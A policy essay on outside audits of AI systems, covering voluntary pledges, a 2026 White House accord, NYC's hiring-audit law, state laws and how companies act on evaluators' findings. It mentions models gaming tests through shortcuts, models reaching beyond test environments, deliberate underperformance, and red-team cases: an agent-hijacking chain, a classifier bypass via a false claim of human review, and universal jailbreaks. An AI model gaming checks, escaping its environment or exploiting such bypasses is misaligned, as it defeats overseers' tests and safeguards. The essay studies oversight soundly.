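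Organisers can reasonably reply that an open-ended contest is very hard to judge, while a fixed list at least makes clear to everyone what counts as winning. McGregor and colleagues argue that nobody can show that a model violates its intended design until the developer has stated what that design is. Leaving the scope of their own contest wide open led to disputes about what counted, a rush towards one kind of attack and new rules overnight.

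DARPA compromised by planting flaws in most of the final's challenges and including eight with no planted flaws, in case the systems found real ones. An AI company could similarly reserve part of its prize money for serious findings not on its list and ask outside judges to decide which deserve it. Judging would cost more than it does for a fixed set of questions, but far less than for a contest with no list.

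The public cannot learn from test results that are kept secret. OpenAI's July announcement gives no reason for its non-disclosure agreement, but an obvious one is that a published method for defeating biological safeguards would help the people those safeguards are meant to stop. Software companies face a milder form of this problem and usually solve it with a time limit on secrecy. Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by the security company Trend Micro, included AI products at its Berlin event in May 2026. A staff member who handled the disclosures wrote afterwards that the details had to stay private until the disclosure period ended, and did not suggest they would stay private after that (Trend Micro, 2026).

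A time limit on secrecy suits AI models less well than software flaws that a vendor can patch for good, because a method that defeats one model's safeguards may also work on the next model or on a competitor's. OpenAI therefore has a reason to keep methods secret indefinitely. That reason does not justify withholding the number of participants, the number of successes and the time it took to fix each fault, because this information would give an attacker little help.

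## How companies respond to guidance, pledges and audit laws

A company usually loses nothing by ignoring guidance, but it can be embarrassed for breaking a public pledge and fined for breaking an audit law. Stronger pressure does not always work better, however. New York City's audit law for hiring software has led to few published audits. Compliance seems to depend as much on how clearly a rule defines whom it covers, and on whether anyone checks, as on whether the rule is compulsory.

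### Government guidance

The best-known American guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the standards institute NIST published in 2023. It sorts a company's work on AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", NIST advises regular assessments by independent assessors, internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers, or both. A company can therefore follow the advice without hiring an outsider.

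NIST's framework is voluntary, and NIST is updating it, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, calls it the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk, but this overlooks ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that also dates from 2023. Outside bodies certify companies against the ISO standard, and Amazon's cloud division and Anthropic both had certificates by early 2025. Companies may pay for a certificate because they can show it to customers. But it covers how a company manages AI, and the certifier does not test whether a model is dangerous.

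Little good evidence exists on how many companies follow NIST's framework. A company can say it "aligns with" the framework without disclosing what it did, so a survey that counted such statements would only measure how many companies claim to follow it.

Some states have given companies a legal reason to follow guidance. A Texas law in force since January 2026 protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. A company that discovers the violation through red-teaming gets the same protection. Colorado's 2024 AI act, as first passed, offered a comparable defence to companies that also fixed the fault, but legislators postponed the act before it took effect. These provisions reduce the loss that a damaging finding can cause, so they might make companies more willing to look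 for faults. But they give the same protection to companies that use only their own staff to look, and the Texas protection applies only to claims under that law.

The UK government has concentrated on the assessors. In its 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance, it promised an £11 million innovation fund and a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics for assessors and work out what skills and information they need. These measures could make assessments cheaper and more accurate, but they give a reluctant company no new reason to commission one.

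### Guidance from the developers themselves

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three uses for outsiders: confirming a developer's own work, testing the model with their own methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. For example, if a developer reports that its model falls just short of a dangerous level of skill at AI research, an outsider could rerun that one test, which takes much less work than repeating all of them. An outsider who reviews the methods instead might ask whether a set of hacking exercises measures the ability to attack real systems or just skill at puzzles, but would miss a programming error in the test.

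The Frontier Model Forum's advice on outside assessment is sensible, but it requires so little that nobody could use it to show that a member had fallen short. The Forum recommends outside assessment "where appropriate", lets developers choose its timing and depth, and would give assessors only the minimum information they need. Even for open-ended testing, it accepts a developer's own employees as assessors if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests. The Forum acknowledges that its advice mostly describes what its members already do or have considered.

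OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is more specific but mostly written for evaluators. OpenAI wants each report to state whether the test measures what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold up or how it compares with other models. The report should also describe the "harness", the software around the model that gives it tools, stores its progress and lets it retry failed steps. The UK AI Security Institute found that raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text it processes, improved its performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so even that budget's score was a lower bound on what the model could do.

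Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks about 13 hours long. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tests by exploiting shortcuts, and excluding those passes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. OpenAI wants evaluators to always check for such shortcuts, refusals, answers the model had already seen, broken tests, and deliberate underperformance. It says that METR and Apollo Research, another evaluator, have had access to its models' written reasoning since GPT-5, which helps them check for deliberate underperformance.

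OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, and in its playbook it asks evaluators to include a run with its own coding tool. But much of the playbook's advice would make a model look more capable, and so more dangerous, which is some reassurance that the advice is not self-serving. More importantly, the playbook does not discuss who should choose or pay the evaluator, or whether the evaluator may publish against the developer's wishes. It also leaves open how to test whether a model tends to act against its users' intentions. Better methods can make an assessment more accurate once a company has agreed to it, but they do little to persuade a reluctant company to agree.

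### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included having independent experts help red-team major new models and rewarding outsiders who reported weaknesses.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies themselves had made public by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

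| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report the model's capabilities | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Use outside red-teamers | 8 |
| Report safety evaluations | 5 |
| Red-team all the listed kinds of risk | 2 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |

Companies did best on commitments that took little effort or helped them sell. Every company described what its model could do, which also serves as advertising, but fewer than a third published safety evaluations. All 16 got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the Institute test their models directly. The average score for rewarding outsiders who report faults was 34%, and eight companies scored zero.

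A zero means that Wang, Huang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so a company that tested its models in private would score the same as one that did nothing. The companies had not promised to publish such evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting. The first seven signatories' commitments also covered only models more powerful than any then available. A signatory that never built such a model arguably had no obligations, and several built few models at all. Later signatories' commitments covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

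Companies would have scored higher if the researchers had taken them at their word. For instance, Salesforce cited its bug bounty as evidence that it encouraged outside reports, but the researchers gave it no credit because it did not say that the bounty covered its AI systems.

The scores can't show what the pledges changed, because nobody scored the companies before they signed or scored similar companies that hadn't signed. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others, and the first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the second group. Wang, Huang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already matched the commitments better. That seems right, so part of the apparent compliance would probably have happened without the pledges.

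They recommend that future pledges be precise, tailored to the companies that sign them and written so that the public can check the results. For example, a company could publish a report six months after signing that lists what it did for each commitment and which of those actions it would not have taken otherwise.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that uses the president's preferred term for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, were not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

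- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and should prevent it from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the faults it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

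By then, three of the signatories had disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. This gave the companies their own reasons to want better controls. The accord created no new legal duties. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

It also had no dates until 3 December, when officials met the companies. Each company agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each is also to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by that date. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then.

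These dates improve on 2023, because on 1 January anyone can ask six companies who their auditor is. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Oddly, companies must also hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the controls that the auditors will check, and they write those standards themselves. A company could write an undemanding standard and pass an honest audit against it.

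The accord also does not define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest, which Desai criticises. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or limit the audit to risks it has already dealt with. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties before they start and to submit to independent quality review. She also says that neither technical evaluators nor conventional assurance firms are automatically qualified to assess a whole AI system. Her firm would gain from rules that favour accredited assessors, but by her own reasoning it is not automatically qualified either.

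Auditors' reports go to the board committee, and the published terms do not require a company to release them. The terms also include no penalty for missing a date or ignoring a finding. Customers and reporters could still embarrass a company that missed its deadline, but would find it much harder to notice one that hired a lenient auditor on time.

### Pressure on the government's own testers

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, is an obvious body to check the companies' auditors. It could repeat a sample of their tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. But the administration has not said how it will monitor the accord, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and CAISSI is poorly placed to help.

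Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The whole amount would pay for between 17 and 33 frontier audits of the cheapest kind. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has run it since. It has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August Congress began to ask why. Without these reports, outsiders have one fewer independent result to compare with the claims of a developer or its auditor.

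Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried in November, that the Center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Their account is anonymous, but it fits an earlier report in The Information, which Reuters described in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the Center to the White House. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress the Center's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the Center more prominence and money.

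Neither outcome is certain, and nobody has shown that the White House altered a result, but the arrangement creates the same kind of conflict of interest as when an auditor depends on a client. An administration that has praised companies for policing themselves would find it awkward if its own testers showed that they had not. Publishing every result on a fixed schedule would be an easier way to reduce the risk than moving the Center to another part of government.

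### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City went further by requiring outside audits for one use of AI. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit online and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

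The audit mostly consists of comparing selection rates. Suppose a program passes 50 of 200 men and 20 of 100 women. The men's selection rate is 25% and the women's is 20%, so the women's "impact ratio" is 20 divided by 25, or 0.8. The auditor calculates this ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of them. The auditor may examine other features of the tool but does not have to. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules largely let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also set no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool without violating this law, though ordinary discrimination law still applies.

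Few employers published audit results at first under New York City's AI audit law. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black found results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. At least 116 had appeared by early November 2024. These searches used different methods, so the rise may partly reflect more thorough searching.

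The most systematic count comes from *Null Compliance* (2024), in which 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). Because the students searched as a job applicant might, the study is good evidence of what an applicant could find, but much weaker evidence of how many employers broke the law.

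### Why a low count is hard to interpret

An outsider who cannot find an employer's audit cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, uses one the law does not cover, is breaking the law, or posted the audit where nobody looked.

The second explanation matters most here because the city's rules define the tools narrowly. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or lets it override other conclusions, including a person's. If a recruiter looks at a program's ranking and then reads the applications before deciding, the employer can say that the ranking was one factor among several. Outsiders can't easily tell whether she ever departs from it. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covers them.

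The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers the law covers, and the study does not show how many. As a hypothetical example, if 60% of them used screening software and a fifth of those uses fell within the rules, the law would cover about 47 employers, and the 18 published audits would mean that 38% complied. The rate would be 90% if the law covered only 20 employers and under 5% if it covered all 391. *Null Compliance* does not treat a missing audit as proof of a violation.

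Employers also have a reason to avoid being covered by the law. Publishing a ratio that looks bad could attract a discrimination lawsuit, which might cost far more than a small fine that the city may never impose. An employer could commission a private audit, dislike the result, and then give its recruiters enough formal discretion that the law no longer applies. The law would then have caused an assessment that would not appear in any count of published audits. It might also have improved hiring, if the recruiters used their discretion well.

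Some employers seem to have simply disobeyed New York City's Local Law 144. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. At 32 companies, the reviewers found 17 possible cases of non-compliance, while the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's checks.

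These were possible violations, and 32 companies are too few to give a rate for the whole city. But they show that the city missed problems even at companies where someone looked. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work well, because applicants who don't know that software ranked them won't know to complain. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. If it now checks employers more actively, and those it warns publish more audits, that would be better evidence that employers had been breaking the law than any count so far.

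Requiring each employer to file a short public statement would fix much of the problem. The employer would say whether it uses screening software and, if it thinks the law does not cover that use, explain why. An employer could file a false statement, but that is easier to punish than silence.

### New state laws on frontier developers

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to get an independent third-party audit every year. It also sets rules on auditors' access, record-keeping and publication, the Transparency Coalition reports. Developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, update it annually and report on new models before deploying them. Auditors should therefore have written material to check developers against, whereas New York's auditors had little beyond a formula.

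A missing audit will also be easier to interpret in Illinois than in New York City. There are few frontier developers, and they clearly include OpenAI and Google, so officials can list the companies and contact any that fail to file. Accuracy is harder to secure if the developer picks and pays the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's usual system. The Coalition, which contributed to the bill's wording, expects auditors to protect their reputations and cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books. But fear of such a collapse did not keep Arthur Andersen honest.

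California passed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups that will draft standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, the state's term for outside assessors. AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. Five of the six companies that signed the White House accord have their headquarters in California, so the register could partly determine who may audit them. However, registration does not necessarily show that an auditor is competent, and the register's effect depends heavily on what counts as an audit. Testing a chatbot without the developer's permission is some of the most independent work, and a broad definition could stop academics and volunteers from doing it.

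Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors, but it does not require anyone to be audited. Legislators may consider a bill based on the commission's advice in early 2027.

| Law | Usual start date for such laws | What it could show, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Whether developers obtain audits, after the first annual round |
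| California SB 813 | 1 January 2027 | Whether experts can agree on standards, once the groups report |
| California AB 1405 | 1 January 2027 | How many assessors register, once the register opens |
| Virginia HB 797 | 1 July 2026 | Whether the commission recommends licences, by early 2027 |

The table lists each state's default start date for laws passed in an ordinary session, but individual duties may start later. None of these laws could have changed much by December 2026, except by leading companies to prepare.

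Once audits appear, it will be hard to tell whether the Illinois law or the White House accord caused them, since both give the same developers reason to hire auditors at about the same time. Microsoft and Amazon may offer a comparison, because they build large models but did not sign the accord. If the Illinois law covers them and they hire auditors only as the law's deadline approaches, while the six signatories do so by the end of 2026, the accord probably made some difference. But two companies are a very small comparison group, and both may also have customers asking for audits.

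## What AI companies do with outside evaluators' findings

The most direct evidence on whether AI companies act on outside assessments comes from the Belfer Center study *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler published in November 2026. They searched for a public record of the company's response to each of 179 serious findings about frontier models and found an adequate record for 25.

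### How the study counted responses

The team collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. Some findings, such as a conclusion that a model is safe, don't call for a response, so the team kept only adverse findings that came from empirical work and concerned an identifiable model or developer. Each finding also had to point to a possible safety hazard of a kind that frontier developers recognise in their published safety frameworks. These criteria left 211 findings. Relying on the companies' frameworks makes it harder for a company to dismiss a finding as outside its responsibility, but it excludes any hazards missing from those frameworks.

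Of the 211 findings, 179 met the team's preset criteria for significant risk. The team counted a company's response only if it was proportionate and the company publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The team found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86.0%).

Suppose an evaluator shows that a chatbot will help plan an attack on a power station. If the company said only that it takes safety seriously, that would not count, because it named no mitigation. A stronger filter released a month later would not count either if the company didn't mention the evaluator. The 154 can therefore include companies that made vague statements or fixed the fault without crediting the evaluator, as well as companies that did nothing.

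Governments seldom forced the issue. The study documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

### Fixes that leave no public record

The 86% measures missing documentation, so the share of findings that companies ignored could be much lower. Companies acted on 14% of the significant findings if they quietly fixed none of the 154, and on 57% if they quietly fixed half.

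Companies may plausibly fix problems privately, because announcing a fix could help someone suing them or show attackers what to try on other models. Companies also control much of the record of outside testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outside testers gave Google DeepMind their raw data and analyses, and the company's own experts rated the harms and wrote the reports. xAI said it had commissioned outside tests but did not name the testers.

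The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the UK AI Security Institute works with developers to find vulnerabilities and "fix them before they are widely used", Computer Weekly reports. He was promoting his own government's institute, but if he is right, a count of published findings would miss some of its best work.

However, a company that has fixed a serious fault can gain from saying so, because customers and regulators like to hear about it. Some of the silence therefore probably does mean inaction, though nobody can say how much. Even a documented response may not show that the finding led to an improvement, because the new safeguard may not work or the company may have already planned it.

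The coding also adds some uncertainty. Coders have to judge whether a mitigation is "proportionate", and even the yes-or-no scoring of the White House commitments produced only 76% agreement between scorers. Companies had at most about three months to respond to findings from August 2026 before the study appeared. Casper has argued in earlier work for giving auditors deeper access, so it would be useful for a team with different views to code a sample of the same findings.

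### Telling a private fix from no fix

The easiest way to check whether a reported fault has been fixed is to repeat the original test. If an evaluator published a method for getting dangerous answers out of a model, anyone with access to the current version can try it again. If the method no longer works, that suggests the fault is gone, even if the company never mentioned it. This check is possible only while the product is still available, and it does not show whether the evaluator's report caused the change, because companies update their models frequently.

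Evaluators could estimate the effect of reporting with a small experiment. They would report a random half of a batch of minor faults immediately, check two months later which faults in the whole batch had disappeared, and then report the rest. If the unreported faults had disappeared just as often as the reported ones, reporting probably made little difference. Evaluators should not try this with faults that could do serious harm in the meantime.

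Internal records would show more directly what companies do with findings. An embedded evaluator of the kind Charnock and colleagues propose could look up when a report arrived, who dealt with it and what they changed. The evaluator could then publish totals without revealing how any attack worked.

Outsiders who test models uninvited need a different system. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, propose a standard form for reporting flaws and a Disclosure Coordination Center to send each report to every company it affects. They say many researchers now either report nothing or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. If the center also recorded the dates of each report and each company's reply, it would produce most of the data that the Belfer Center study lacked. Companies can supply such dates when they want to. OpenAI published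 an account of unusual activity by its models during a UK AI Security Institute evaluation, including the date the institute noticed it (28 July 2026) and how long it took to contain (about an hour).

Securities filings are another possible source of evidence. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) describes a method in which a language model reads the filings that companies made around the time of an AI incident. The model records a company response if a filing reports a consequence of the incident, such as a recall or an investigation, or a measure that the company links to the incident. Companies can face penalties for misleading investors, so a filing deserves more trust than a blog post. But most fixes to a model are too minor to appear in a filing, and many private companies don't file.

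### Fixes after government testing

Some responses are well documented. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described faults that government testers had found in their systems and the repairs that followed.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the US government's testing body, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The testers at first thought the vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a trick for hijacking the AI agent itself. The full attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

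The UK institute worked with OpenAI for longer. From May 2025 it tested the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons. It used prototypes, model versions without some of their guardrails, and the written reasoning of the company's monitoring models. After the testers attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them and the testers tried again. The testers produced more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to product changes, better enforcement of the product's rules, and further training of the classifiers that detect dangerous requests and answers. By the end, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger.

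Anthropic gave US and UK government testers early versions of its classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers could get past them by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content, a weakness that Anthropic then patched. The testers also developed a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many dangerous requests. Anthropic responded by restructuring the safeguards to address the whole class of attack, a much larger change than blocking one example.

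These accounts show that outside findings can lead to fast and substantial fixes, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens, because each company chose which cases to describe. OpenAI says only that "some" of the UK reports led to each kind of fix, and doesn't say how many, if any, led to none. But the UK institute tested repeatedly, so it could judge the fixes as well as the faults. Its view that the safeguards improved is more convincing than OpenAI's word alone.

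A later case lacked that final check. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from testing the final version. OpenAI said its own campaigns with external testers had confirmed that the launched version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public had only OpenAI's word for this, and that OpenAI had no obligation to listen to the institute. The fix may well have worked, but a company that controls the release date can launch before anyone has confirmed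 a repair.

The US government has shown that it can stop a release. Anthropic made its Fable 5 model public on 9 June 2026, and three days later the government barred non-US citizens from using Fable or its less restricted version, Mythos. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not tell who was a citizen. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the order was prompted by Amazon's discovery of a jailbreak, that the flaw has since been addressed and that the government has lifted the restrictions. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so it is not a typical outside evaluator, and most evaluators could not expect the White House to act on their findings within days.

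### Face analysis in 2017 and 2018

An older case, unlike the recent ones, includes the same measurement before and after publication. In 2017, researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified people's gender from photographs. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products misclassified lighter-skinned men less than 1% of the time, but darker-skinned women far more often.

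The researchers sent the companies their results before publishing them as *Gender Shades* in early 2018. All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs and added two companies (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Company | In the first audit? | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same error, August 2018 |
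|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% |

Kairos and Amazon, the two unaudited companies, had error rates in 2018 similar to those of the audited companies in 2017. This makes it less likely that the whole industry was improving anyway. But Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 figures for either company, so both might also have improved from an even worse start. Five companies are a small sample, and the three audited ones knew which test they had failed, so they could have improved more on that kind of photograph than on others.

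Later work suggests that the repairs were narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) tested several face-analysis tasks on a new set of celebrity photographs. Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which researchers had publicly audited both companies. The improvement is still valuable, and it carried over to new photographs, but *Saving Face* suggests that outside audits may lead companies to address only the audited tasks. An AI developer whose auditors always run the same hacking exercises may therefore get good at preventing the kinds of hacking those exercises test and little else.

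Twitter's image-cropping tool chose which part of a photograph to show in a preview. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recounts that audits by outside researchers and Twitter's own team both confirmed that the tool favoured white faces, and that the company stopped using it for most previews rather than just repairing it.

### Why some findings get a response

The face-analysis audits named a few companies and gave each a score that anyone could compare with its rivals' scores. Customers could run the same test on the public product, so a company could not easily deny the result or pretend to have fixed the problem. The researchers also repeated the test later. Many of the findings in the Belfer Center study had no such follow-up, and no general rule required companies to reply to them.

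Publicity is probably only part of the explanation. A gender classifier that makes fewer mistakes is a better product, so Microsoft and IBM had commercial reasons to improve theirs. A stricter chatbot filter, however, may annoy users by refusing harmless requests, and delaying a release can let competitors catch up. Face analysis is also a famous case because the companies responded, so a fair comparison would need a sample of audits from that period that includes those companies ignored.

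The government tests led to fixes with less publicity. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to the testing, and the testers gave them detailed descriptions of each attack, which are far more useful to an engineer than a low score. UK AISI had this role in mind from early on. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* said the science was too immature for evaluators to certify a system as safe, but that their feedback could help developers improve their safeguards. However, a company can stop cooperating at any time. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* warns that if evaluation on companies' terms becomes normal, it will mainly serve developers' needs.

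### Paying for a response as well as an assessment

The Belfer Center study also compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI companies would respond more consistently with formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up like those in other sectors.

US regulators in other industries have several ways of getting companies to respond to inspection findings. After inspecting a food or drug plant, the Food and Drug Administration can give the company a written list of problems. The company must reply within 15 business days if it wants the agency to consider its answer before deciding whether to send a warning letter. A nuclear operator that receives a notice of violation normally has to explain what it has done to fix the problem and when it will fully comply. The Public Company Accounting Oversight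 Board, which inspects accounting firms, keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for a year and publishes them only if the firm has not dealt with them by then.

The closest model for AI evaluators may be the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order changes. The Secretary of Transportation must answer the board's recommendations to the department in writing within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting any of them. A similar duty would suit AI. Developers would have to say when they rejected a finding, but they could still reject it, because evaluators are sometimes wrong and a fix can do more harm than the fault.

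If a purchasing rule requires only an audit report, the supplier earns the same amount whether it repairs the faults or ignores them. Without any law, the buyer could also require a written reply to each finding, stating what the supplier changed and when, or why it changed nothing, and have the assessor test the repairs. Suppose the report is confidential and an $8 million repair would save the supplier only $5 million. The supplier won't make the repair. But if the buyer withholds $4 million of the contract price until the assessor confirms the repair, ignoring the fault costs the supplier $9 million, and the repair becomes worthwhile.

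Requiring companies to answer findings will make some of them less willing to be assessed. The problem is modest for a large contract, because the supplier still wants the business. It is bigger for a grant that covers only the assessor's fee, because having to answer a bad finding can hurt a developer more than a free test helps it. The funder of such a grant could ask for the reply in confidence and publish only how many findings the company fixed, rejected or left unanswered.

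## What suppliers, buyers and evaluators report

Public records can show that a supplier published no test results, but rarely why. Interviews with people who sell and buy AI products give some of the reasons, and evaluators' accounts of their own work show what terms they accept in return for access. All three groups have an interest in making their own role look good, so it helps to compare what they say with what they did.

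### The factsheet that local governments use

The GovAI Coalition began as a group of US state and local governments and now has more than 600 public-sector members. It asks AI suppliers to complete a factsheet of 23 open-ended questions on topics such as a product's purpose, training data, performance and any independent evaluations. Suppliers generally have to submit one to join the Coalition or sell to its members, so it acts as a mild purchasing rule that accepts self-attestation. The Coalition keeps a public registry of completed factsheets. Its reviewers mainly check that the answers are complete and leave each government to judge their quality.

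Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed factsheets and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies. Two researchers scored how much each factsheet disclosed, from 1 to 3, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy and Technology. Sixteen factsheets got the top score for explaining what the product is meant to do, while 22 got the lowest score for training data. None got the top score for performance, and 21 gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy.

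The numbers that suppliers did provide were of little use to buyers. None of the reported tests used public data, so a city could not repeat them or compare two products. When asked about performance, one supplier said its product cut the time it takes to write a report by 70 to 90 percent. That figure helps a city decide whether the product is worth the price, but it doesn't measure how often the reports are wrong. The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments were also more willing to describe what their models could do than to publish safety evaluations.

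The interviews help explain these answers. Suppliers saw the registry as a way to advertise, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. They also worried that competitors would read what they wrote, because public-records laws can require a government to release it. Many had built their product on another company's model and did not know how that company had trained it. Contractors raised the same problem about the GSA clause.

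Buyers put less pressure on suppliers than one might expect. A finance specialist at one city wanted to know only how a product would "solve the problem", not the technical details. Others cared a good deal about training data, but buyers and suppliers both acknowledged that agencies may lack the staff to interpret detailed answers. A supplier therefore probably loses very little by answering vaguely. Buyers in the economists' model assume the worst of a silent seller, but these buyers are more likely to ask a follow-up question or do nothing.

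### What would make the effort worthwhile

Suppliers mostly wanted sales, and one said that sharing more had led to better opportunities in state and local government. Most supported more rigorous evaluation, often because it would set their product apart or keep it away from customers it did not suit. Some participants wanted ready-made answers for widely used models, so that suppliers would not have to guess about systems they did not build. A privacy specialist at another city recalled a supplier that trusted the exercise "wasn't a 'gotcha'" and so answered as well as it could.

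The enthusiasm for rigorous evaluation is hard to reconcile with the factsheets. Praising evaluation in an interview does not carry the risk that publishing a poor result does. Kuehnert and colleagues also asked about badges, better placement in the registry and faster contracts, but do not report those answers separately, so the study cannot show which reward would persuade a supplier to pay for an outside assessment.

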